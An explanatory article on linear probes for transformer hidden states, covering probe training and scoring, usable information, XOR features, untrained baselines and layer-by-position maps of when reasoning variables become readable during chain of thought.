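# Linear Probes for Reasoning Variables and Simple Task Variables in Transformers

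## What is a linear probe, and which variables can it look for?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a neural network's internal activity, while leaving the network unchanged. That activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can read by eye. If a probe can predict from such a list whether a sentence is in the past tense, then the list carries some trace of tense in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Researchers use probes to find where in a network such information appears, and have also trained probes on language models working on logic puzzles, arithmetic and other problems that take several steps. It is less clear whether probes can predict the results of those steps as well as they predict facts stated in the text, or what a good score on either would show.

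### From text to hidden states

The networks probed here are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers learned in training. In gpt-oss-120b, each vector has 2,880 numbers.

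The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

x′ = x + attention(x)

next x = x′ + feedforward(x′)

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. The hidden state h at layer l and position t is this sum for token t after l layers have added their outputs. At layer 0, it is the starting vector, before any layer has added to it.

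For example, the puzzle "Max is red. Red things are round. Round things are cold. Is Max cold?" has 18 tokens if every word and punctuation mark is one token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the model list in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). With layer 0 included, it produces 33 × 18 = 594 hidden states for the puzzle, and a researcher can attach a probe to any of them.

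The choice of position matters because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state over the word "red" in the first sentence is the same whatever rules come after it, so a probe there could not detect whether Max is cold. Only the last token can attend to the whole puzzle, which is why *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input. The model also produces its answer from this position. After the final layer, a matrix turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

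### The probe itself

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hidden state indicates that Max is cold. The researcher writes a few thousand puzzles of the same form, some with the answer yes and some with the answer no, and runs the model on each. From every run the researcher saves the hidden state at one chosen layer and position and pairs it with the correct label. The model stays frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. The probe is the formula that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave:

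p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a grid of weights with one row per label, and b holds one extra number per label. To score a label, the probe multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching weight in that label's row, adds up the products, and then adds the label's entry in b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, suppose h has only two coordinates, (2, −1), the "yes" row is (1, 0.5), the "no" row is (−1, 0), and b is zero. The scores are 1.5 for "yes" and −2 for "no", and softmax gives "yes" a probability of about 97%.

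With two labels, a single weighted sum and a sigmoid function are enough. Such a probe on the Llama model has 4,097 parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary in a 4,096-dimensional space, and its success depends on how well it separates the "cold" puzzles from the others. For a numerical variable, such as a running total, linear regression replaces softmax.

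Training means choosing W and b to minimize a loss, usually cross-entropy. This is the average over all examples of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. In the invented example, the loss is 0.03 if the correct label is "yes" and 3.53 if it is "no", so confident errors increase the loss sharply. Most studies add an L2 penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and perhaps only a few thousand examples can fit chance patterns in the sample. Fitting them tends to require large weights, which the penalty discourages. Alain and Bengio point out that the cross-entropy problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

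Many researchers also standardise the hidden states first, shifting and rescaling each coordinate to a mean of zero and a common spread. This helps when comparing layers, because the vectors can grow longer with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average length of the residual-stream vector grew by a factor of 8.8 over the five layers studied in a Llama model, and by 3.1 in the older GPT-J. Longer vectors need smaller weights to produce the same score, so without standardising, a fixed L2 penalty would restrain the probe less in late layers than in early ones.

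A larger classifier would usually score higher than a linear probe. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) gives the common reason for using a linear probe anyway: a more expressive probe could carry out some of the computation itself, so its score would reflect both its own computation and the model's. A linear probe's training can also account for part of a high score, though the risk is smaller.

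### Scoring a probe

A probe's score on its training examples is a poor measure of how well it works on new ones, so researchers split the data into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use a validation set to help choose settings such as the strength of the penalty, and report the score on a test set that they used for neither step.

The way to divide examples into training and test sets depends on how the examples were produced. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), each question yields a series of hidden states from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. States from the same chain closely resemble each other, so the study divides the questions, rather than the individual states, into five groups. It scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe is tested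 on a chain it was trained on.

The simplest score for a probe is accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score of a guess that ignores the hidden state. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether transplanting a given hidden state into a run without a chain of thought will make the model answer correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this works for only 17% of states on average, so always predicting failure would give 83% accuracy without using the hidden state at all. The paper instead reports AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, even when the labels are imbalanced, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

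A variable is decodable from a hidden state if a specified kind of probe predicts it on held-out examples better than a specified baseline. Decodability depends on both the hidden state and the probe, and it does not show that the model uses the variable.

### Where the method came from

Alain and Bengio developed their probes on image classifiers. They compare the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they measure it without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they trained probes to predict the category at successive depths. The error rate was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last, and it fell almost without interruption in between. Nothing in the training required this of the middle layers, since the training loss applies directly only to the final layer.

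In the same paper, Alain and Bengio also fitted probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Passing the image through the network's random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned the property being probed.

Language researchers arrived at the idea separately. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Linear probes have changed little since. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) fits a separate softmax probe at every layer and at successive stages of training to track hidden grammatical symbols as they become readable.

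### Five things to look for

Belinkov also stresses that the researcher must choose the property in advance and have labels for it. A probe cannot be used to discover that a model represents something nobody thought to label. The choice of target therefore largely determines what an experiment can show, and even the puzzle about Max offers five quite different targets.

| Target | Value in the Max puzzle | Source of the label |
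|---|---|---|
| Stated property | red | The first sentence |
| Intermediate value | round | One rule applied to the first sentence |
| Conclusion | cold | Two rules applied in turn |
| Correctness of the model's answer | right, if the model answers yes | Comparison of the model's output with the conclusion |
| Task identity | logic puzzle | The dataset that the prompt came from |

A probe for "red" tests whether a fact stated in the text is still readable at a later layer or position. A probe for "round" tests whether an intermediate step is readable. The puzzle contains the word "round" but no sentence says that Max is round, so a useful set of puzzles would include some where the word appears and Max is not round. A probe for "cold" tests whether the final conclusion is readable. If it is readable before the model has written anything, the model may have worked it out internally, but this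 evidence is weaker than it seems because the text already determines all three labels.

Unlike the other labels, correctness depends on the model as well as the puzzle, so two models can receive opposite labels for the same four sentences. If a model never errs, every example has the same label and a correctness probe can't be trained. Task identity is also the same for all the Max puzzles. To train a probe for it, a researcher must add prompts from other tasks, such as arithmetic problems or film reviews, and the probe can then succeed by using any feature that distinguishes the sources.

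Studies presented as being about reasoning have probed for the last four targets and mostly not for the first. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a different kind of label for each task. For strings of nested brackets, the label is the number of brackets open at each step, which is an intermediate value. For PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles much like the one about Max, it is whether the final statement is true. For school arithmetic problems, it is the type of operation in each step, which is closer to a stated property because a written step usually includes a plus or minus sign. Zhang and colleagues (2025) probed reasoning traces for whether the model's own answer was correct.

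Researchers tend to probe for task identity by accident. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive problems with perfect accuracy, but each type of problem came from its own dataset. The probes could therefore have been detecting either the type of reasoning or the dataset.

Probing work tends to neglect properties stated in the prompt, but at least one paper includes them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that do their intermediate steps in vectors instead of words, on a task where each step updates a running value. Its probes look for the current value, the next value, the final answer and each of the input tokens. The input-token probes are useful because a result such as 80% accuracy on the final answer is hard to interpret without knowing how accurately the same kind of probe,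 on the same hidden states, finds something the prompt stated explicitly.

### From simple to reasoning variables

Red, round and cold differ in how much inference they require. Red takes none, round takes one step and cold takes two, and adding "Cold things are heavy" would create a target three steps away. As a working definition, a simple variable is one that the input states or that a single lookup supplies, while a reasoning variable requires combining several parts of the input. Round is a reasoning variable by this definition, though only barely, because it requires combining the first two sentences.

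Recalled facts are hard to classify as either simple or reasoning variables. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an invented world of 1,000 entities with numerical attributes, then asked them questions such as which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is the tallest. The prompt doesn't give the heights, so the model has to have memorised them. Their "fact probe" reads the hidden state over an entity's name and predicts that entity's value. This value is a simple variable because it takes a single lookup, but the model has to recall it rather than copy it from the prompt. Their "answer probe" reads the hidden state at the last position of the question and predicts the answer, which is a reasoning variable because it depends on comparing three recalled values.

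Pengmei and colleagues set the difficulty of their tasks by the number of facts that a question combines, which is close to counting steps. Their results suggest that this count is only a rough guide. Models trained to answer without a chain of thought reached 91% accuracy at picking the largest or smallest of three values for entities that had never appeared in such questions during training, but 18% at sorting three entities by value. Both tasks draw on three facts, so a scale from simple to reasoning variables must also reflect what the model has to do with the facts.

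## What does a probe measure when the input already fixes the answer?

The text of the Max puzzle determines that Max is cold, and a transformer computes all its hidden states from that text. It is therefore odd to say that a probe at layer 20 found information about the conclusion that was missing at layer 2. In the information-theoretic sense, later layers cannot contain more information about the conclusion than earlier ones.

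### What a layer cannot add

That sense comes from information theory. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, for a reader with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality states that for any function t,

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing X can lose information about Y but cannot add any. Let X be the prompt, Y the conclusion, and H₁, H₂ and so on the complete layers, each with its hidden states at all positions. Every layer is a function of the one before, so

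I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; H₁) ≥ I(Y; H₂) ≥ …

If half of the Max puzzles have the answer yes, the prompt holds exactly one bit about the answer, and no layer can hold more. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues applied this argument to BERT, an early transformer language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same vectors.

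At a single position, however, information about the answer can increase from one layer to the next. At layer 0, the hidden state at the final question mark is the same in every puzzle, so it holds zero bits about Max. Attention can raise this to one bit by bringing in information from earlier positions. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the new state is a function of several states in the layer below. Some of the improvement that probes show at the last position could come just from attention moving information there.

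In the strict sense, though, the information reaches the last token almost at once. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final state at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. The paper also compares the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and finds no two alike at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end, and the threshold for a match was one millionth. So after one layer the last token's state identifies the prompt, and therefore whether Max is red, round or cold. From there on, the mutual information between the state and the label is the same for all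 three labels at every layer.

Probe scores vary by layer because a linear probe can use only one weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from a layer's hidden states by a different method, running the model on candidate tokens until the resulting state matched the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, they got every token right, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

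### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily a property can be extracted, but they offered no definition of ease. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one a few weeks earlier. They begin by choosing a set V of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Then they define

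H_V(Y | h) = the lowest average of −log p that any predictor in V can reach when it sees h

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log p that any predictor in V can reach without seeing h

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h)

where p is again the probability given to the correct label. The last quantity is the V-information, or usable information, from h to Y. Its ingredients are ordinary cross-entropy losses. With equal numbers of yes and no answers, the best loss without h is log 2, or 0.69. If a linear probe brings the loss on new puzzles down to 0.20, it has extracted 0.49 of a possible 0.69. For linear regression under a suitable Gaussian model, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals R², the share of variance explained, times the variance of the target. Many familiar probe scores are thus already measures of usable information, or close relatives of it.

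V-information can rise with processing when V is restricted, but not when V contains every possible function, because it is then just mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary text classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. A transformer layer can do the same. A linear probe on layer 11 in effect reads layer 10 through the attention and feed-forward computation between them, which no linear probe on layer 10 could reproduce. Usable information can also fall with depth if a later layer rearranges a variable into a form that a linear probe can no longer recover.

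### AND and XOR

In the smallest case, the hidden state holds two facts, h = (x₁, x₂), where each coordinate is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally likely. AND is 1 when both coordinates are 1, and XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is. XOR arises naturally from negation. Suppose a sentence says that a city is, or is not, in a certain country. Let x₁ be 1 if the city is in that country, and let x₂ be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The sentence is then true when exactly one of the two is 1.

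The rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 gets AND right on all four points. No linear rule does the same for XOR. It would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b for which w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, while b and w₁ + w₂ + b are both zero or less. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would then have to be both positive and not positive. The best linear accuracy on XOR is therefore 75%, which the rule x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 (OR) reaches because it fails only on (1, 1).

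Logistic regression does not even find that rule. With zero weights, it gives every point a probability of 50%. Raising w₁ slightly would improve the prediction at (1, 0) and worsen the one at (1, 1) by the same amount, and small changes to w₂ or b cancel out in the same way. The loss is convex with a single minimum, so the fitted probe has zero weights. Its loss is 0.69, the same as without h, even though h completely determines XOR.

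Now add a third coordinate, x₁x₂. A single neuron can supply it by computing x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. XOR then becomes an exact weighted sum:

XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

| Hidden state | Target | Best linear accuracy | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | AND | 100% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| (x₁, x₂) | XOR | 75% | 0.69 | 0 |
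| (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | XOR | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mutual information is in nats, like the losses. It is lower for AND than for XOR because AND is 1 only a quarter of the time and so is easier to guess. Between the second and third rows, one neuron makes XOR go from unreadable to perfectly readable without changing the mutual information.

### XORs that nobody asked for

If XOR is unreadable at one layer and readable at the next, some computation has taken place between them. This does not show that the model has learned to compute XOR as a step towards anything, and a well-known case suggests that it may not have.

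In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) took 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, along with 1,500 negated ones, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama 2 13B, at the final full stop, could distinguish Alice from Bob and negated from plain statements. They could also detect with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (the XOR of the two features), a variable with no obvious use. Marks had expected the experiment to refute the idea that models encode such XORs, and then found the same result with other unrelated pairs of features. In one test, passages of random text ended with "true" or "false", followed by "banana" or "shed". If this extended to XORs of any number of features, N features would produce roughly 2ᴺ variables that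 probes could read, far more than would be useful for any model to compute.

The result did not hold in every test. One reader who replied to the post tried a different model on product reviews and got accuracy above 90% on each of the two features but no more than 75% on their XOR. Another reader tested Pythia-70m, a very small language model, and found XOR accuracy above 75% only at the last layer and at one stage of training. The baseline is 75%, as in the toy example, because a probe can reach it by detecting OR.

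A network can encode a variable that it has no use for, because some variables are linearly readable even without training. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a wide enough layer of ReLU neurons with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable, provided that only a few features are active at once. To read the AND of two features, they split the neurons by whether their weights for those features have the same sign or opposite signs, then subtract the opposite-sign group's total output from the same-sign group's. If only one of the two features is active, the groups have the same average output and the difference is near zero. If both are active, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights partly cancel, so the difference is positive. For example, with standard normal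 weights and no other active features, the average output is 0.40 in both groups when one feature is active, but 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group when both are. The random error in the difference shrinks as the layer gets wider. If the original features are still readable too, then so is XOR, by the formula above. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain what Marks saw.

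Marks had already tested a version of this idea and found evidence against it. After shuffling the numbers within each of Llama's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model has learned, Marks could still read the individual features, but the probe for "Alice" XOR "not" no longer beat 75%. A reply to the post reported that stacks of random ReLU layers made XORs readable only if the input contained many copies of each feature. So XORs can become readable by accident given the right inputs, but that probably doesn't fully explain the Llama 2 result. Marks leaned towards a different kind of accident, in which a trained model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the XOR, and the probe adds up their weak signals. Another reply proposed that the two features interfere with each other. If some attention heads carry both, "not" would affect the hidden state slightly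 differently when "Alice" is also present, and a probe could pick up the difference.

If these explanations are right, the signal should be weak, and there is some evidence that it is. In Marks's data, the two original features lay along the first and third principal components, whereas the XOR began to appear only from the sixth onwards. A probe's accuracy alone does not show this difference. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that a linear boundary separates, perhaps by a tiny margin, from features that a weighted sum reproduces to within a small error. A probe with 99% accuracy could have found either kind, but only the second is sure to be useful to the next layer, which may be unable to compute anything from the first.

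### The untrained network as a baseline

Random layers can make new variables readable, so researchers need to compare a probe's score with the score of the same probe on an untrained network. This network has the same architecture and is given the same prompts, but its learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares networks in which every weight is random with networks that keep their learned token vectors. If the token vectors are kept, the baseline includes whatever the model has learned about individual words, and the remaining difference in score comes from the learned layers.

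A model's trained layers can contribute only modestly to a probe's score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes on Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. When the token vectors were kept and the layers were randomised 100 times, the probes still explained about 38% of the variance at the last layer. The trained model scored higher by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores, so its layers do contribute some geographic information. But reporting only the trained model's score would have meant crediting the layers with much of the information already present in the token vectors.

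In other cases, probes score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a small graph transformer, trained to design molecules, for the chemical properties of 32,054 compounds. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained, and for molecular size and weight, the untrained copy scored slightly higher. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so it had learned something that the probes could not detect.

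This baseline matters most for simple variables. In Marks's shuffled Llama, a linear probe could still detect "Alice" and "not", because the same word always enters the network as the same vector and leaves a trace even after the layers scramble it. A probe could no longer detect whether the statement was true. A high score for a word in the prompt is therefore little evidence of what the model learned in training, while a high score for truth is harder to get without training.

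Passing the test doesn't show that the model uses the variable. "Alice" XOR "not" passes because a probe can read it from the trained model and not from the shuffled one, but it has no apparent purpose. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' hidden states. An untrained baseline can rule out the architecture and the input as the source of a probe's score, but a researcher has to intervene on the hidden states to find out whether the model uses the variable.

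### Should probes be linear?

The XOR example also shows how a linear probe can fail in the opposite direction. In h = (x₁, x₂) the answer is fully determined and the fitted probe is at chance. Real models offer milder cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A failed linear probe is thus no proof that a variable is absent, and Pimentel and colleagues drew a radical conclusion from this: always use the best probe available, however complex. Their reasoning is that any probe's loss gives a lower bound on mutual information,

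I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's expected loss)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view there is no difference between a probe that finds the answer in the representation and one that learns to work it out, and a weak probe just underestimates what is there.

A tight bound on mutual information only estimates a quantity we already know. If the last state identifies the whole prompt from the first layer onwards, a perfect probe could solve the Max puzzle itself at any layer, so it would score the same at every layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and say that perfect probes could reveal facts about language but none about the representations. Their own probes were far from perfect. They used deep nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each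 word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the word alone. Yet BERT scored slightly lower than fastText in six of the languages, because the probes had only finite data to learn from. Even a large probe is limited in what it can extract, so every practical score measures usable information for some V, and the disagreement is over which V to pick.

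A strong case for a small one comes from *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026).

*Steerable but Not Decodable* trained nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, on six language models. In a task about the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. However, the same kind of probe scored 88% to 99% when trained on shuffled labels, a check known as a control task. The first result therefore reflected the probe's own capacity and was not evidence about the models. In 5 of the study's 72 combinations of model and task, though, the nonlinear probe passed this check and was the only method that found the answer.

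Another argument for linear probes is that the model's own components read the hidden state in much the same way. After a rescaling step, attention heads, feed-forward neurons and the output matrix all start by taking weighted sums of it. A variable that a linear probe can read is therefore in a form that a single neuron could also read. But a neuron then applies a nonlinear function, and one neuron was enough to make XOR readable. A variable that a linear probe misses may become usable after one more layer, so the boundary between linear and nonlinear is partly a convention. The number of layers is no better a measure of a probe's power, since, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, one sufficiently wide hidden layer can represent practically any function.

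For reasoning variables, the decisive advantage of the linear convention is that a linear probe can't do the missing computation itself. The state (x₁, x₂) can be described equally well as storing XOR in nonlinear form or as coming before XOR has been computed. A nonlinear probe would score 100% either way because it can compute XOR itself, and a test with shuffled labels would not reveal this if the rule carries over to new examples. A linear probe scores at chance until some layer has computed XOR. Its accuracy doesn't explain why the layer did so, but it does show that the step has happened, which is what a comparison between "red" and "cold" needs. A nonlinear probe is still worth running on the same states. If a linear probe can't decode "cold" but a small nonlinear one easily can, the information needed for the conclusion has reached that position, and at most a short computation is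 missing.

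## At which layers and token positions do task variables become readable?

A probe score describes one layer and one token position. To find where a variable becomes readable, researchers fit the same kind of probe at every layer and position and arrange the scores in a grid. Most of these studies use artificial tasks so that the researchers know the correct value of every intermediate step.

### Making a map of probe scores

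To map the variable "cold" in the Llama model, a researcher first writes several thousand versions of the Max puzzle from one template, so that each token position has the same role in every puzzle. For example, the third token is always Max's colour and the last is always the question mark. The researcher runs the model once on each puzzle and saves all 594 hidden states, 33 for each of the 18 tokens. At two bytes per number, this takes about 5 MB per puzzle, or 24 GB for 5,000 puzzles.

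The researcher then fits 594 probes, each on the states from one layer and one position. The researcher tunes each probe on validation puzzles and enters its test score in the grid. In the finished grid, the columns are token positions, the rows are layers and the colours show the scores. Mapping "red" or "round" takes another 594 probes on the same saved states.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses 64% of the examples to fit each probe, 16% to choose among versions saved during training, and 20% to compute the reported score. One set of maps for sequences of seven inputs required 896 probes.

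With so many cells, the highest score is partly due to luck. If 594 probes guessed randomly and independently on 1,000 yes-or-no test puzzles, the best would score about 55%. A researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the cell on validation data and then reporting its test score.

A map of probe accuracy by layer and position can also reveal unintended correlations in the data. Suppose the answer depends on whether the third sentence ends in "cold" or "warm". Earlier tokens can't attend to that word, so probes at those positions should perform at chance in every layer. If one does better, something earlier in the puzzle must correlate with the answer, perhaps because red things are cold more often than blue things in the data.

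### Flat, rising and falling curves

Each column of the map gives a curve of score against layer. If the curve is high from layer 0, the probe can read the variable from the token itself, as a probe for "red" would at the word "red". At the final question mark, all curves start at chance, and even the one for "red" rises only as attention copies the information to that position. Plotting it next to the curve for "cold" shows by which layer copying alone can make a variable readable.

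Pengmei and colleagues probed their 12-layer transformers, which had to pick the entity with the largest or smallest of several memorised values. In models trained to answer directly, the answer probe failed in the early layers, improved through the middle layers and peaked near the output. In models trained to write the values down first, the probe scored high at every layer. These models had already written the values into the text, so they had much less left to compute, and the high early scores do not show that the answer was available immediately.

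Pengmei and colleagues repeated the probes throughout training, so their results show how probe accuracy varies with both layer and training step. With three entities and the largest training set, models with a chain of thought reached half their eventual accuracy on new entities after about 12,000 steps, while models without one took 62,000 to 65,000. Pengmei and colleagues define the fact probe but report results only for the answer probe. Results for the fact probe across layers and training steps could have shown whether the individual values become readable before the winner does.

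Probe accuracy can rise across layers because of differences in task format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reports that accuracy climbed from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32, and attributes the whole increase to these differences.

The layer at which a variable counts as readable also depends on how the researcher defines the onset. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) first probed five depths, spaced a quarter of the network apart, and defined the onset as the first depth with an AUROC of at least 0.65. On this coarse grid, one score that passes by chance can move the onset by 25% of the network's depth. The study then fitted probes at 21 depths and required two consecutive depths to pass.

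If a curve falls in the late layers, the variable has probably changed into a form that the probe can't use. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, a 2026 workshop paper, found a steep drop of this kind. It used PrOntoQA problems that take one to five steps to solve, and compared two models built on the same 28-layer Qwen2.5 base. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on chains of thought, and the other was an ordinary instruction-following model. The probes mapped hidden states to points in five dimensions and were trained to make the distances between points match differences in reasoning depth.

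*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, the author's own account, reports that when the probe used straight-line distances, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances in the DeepSeek model was about 0.97 from layer 8 to layer 21. It fell to 0.84 at layer 23, recovered to 0.91 at layer 25, and dropped to 0.49 at layer 27. In the other model it was still 0.96 at layer 27. When the probe used hyperbolic distances, which grow much faster towards the edge of the space, the correlation at layer 27 was 0.97 in both models.

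So the information was still there at layer 27, and a different probe could recover it. The author links the drop to compression, since the effective number of dimensions in the DeepSeek states fell by 43% between layers 25 and 27. But the study covers only one pair of models, both in a reduced-precision format. Problems with longer chains of reasoning are also usually longer, so the probes may have been detecting problem length. A plain classifier might not have shown the same drop.

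### Before or during the chain of thought?

Applying probes at successive token positions within a layer shows when a value becomes readable as the model reads and writes. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether models have already worked out the answer when they begin their chain of thought. If they have, the chain of thought could merely present reasoning for an answer already reached.

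Kudo and colleagues used short chains of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. After three solved examples, the model restates the equations and solves them one at a time, writing "B = 5", then "A = 1 + 5", then "A = 6". They trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position, with 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5. They considered a value settled at the first position where the probe at any layer exceeded 90% accuracy.

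For Qwen2.5-7B, the best scores at any layer and position were as follows on three of the five difficulty levels:

| Problem | Variable | Steps needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 36% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 48% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17% | 100% |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 44% | 24% |
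| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18% | 100% |

Before the chain of thought began, probes could reliably read only the value stated in the problem. Every value the model had to calculate for the answer became reliably readable during the chain, typically a few tokens before the model wrote it down. The same held for nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on the two-step problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". The best probe scores before the chain were 29% to 67% for B and 18% to 26% for A. During the chain, the best scores were at least 93% for both.

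Probes on five of the nine models predicted A with exactly 17.8% accuracy before the chain. Random guessing among ten digits would give 10%, but the digits are not equally common, and 17.8% is probably the frequency of the most common one. If so, those probes recovered no information about A.

The scores of around 50% for one-step values are more ambiguous. A linear probe can't compute XOR, but it can add. If a hidden state holds two digits a and b as quantities, a probe can give each possible answer k the score

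2k(a + b) − k²

which is highest when k equals a + b. The actual problems mix addition and subtraction, so this rule can't solve all of them, but it could account for some of the partial success. The unneeded variable C points the same way. Before the chain, it was almost as readable as B, which the model did need. The difference appeared only once the model began to write: the score for B rose to 100%, while the score for C never got above 24%. The partial signal may therefore come from having two digits close together in the text, though this explanation is untested.

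How one describes such a signal depends on the threshold. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, cited the rise in B's score before the chain as a sign that the model had already computed B, although the best score was only 50%. The later paper calls the increase modest.

Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching to find out what the model relied on. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on one problem, replaced its hidden states over one equation and four layers at a time with those from a problem with a different answer, and checked whether the output changed to that answer. Replacing the states over "B = 2 + 3" in the original problem had almost no effect on the digit the model wrote after "B =" in its chain, but replacing them where the chain restates the equation did change the digit. When the model later wrote "A = 1 + 5", the 5 depended on the states over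 "B = 5" and no longer on those over "B = 2 + 3", so the model apparently reused the written result instead of calculating it again. In some of the other model families, the original problem also had a weak influence.

This is good evidence that the model used the chain to compute its answers in these experiments. But the format encouraged this, because the model had to copy out every equation before solving it and so had little need to go back to the problem. Kudo and colleagues also tried examples in which the chain gave only the results, "B = 5, A = 6". With these, the best score for B before the chain was 70%, compared with 51% in the longer format. The model may compute more while reading the problem when the examples have shorter chains.

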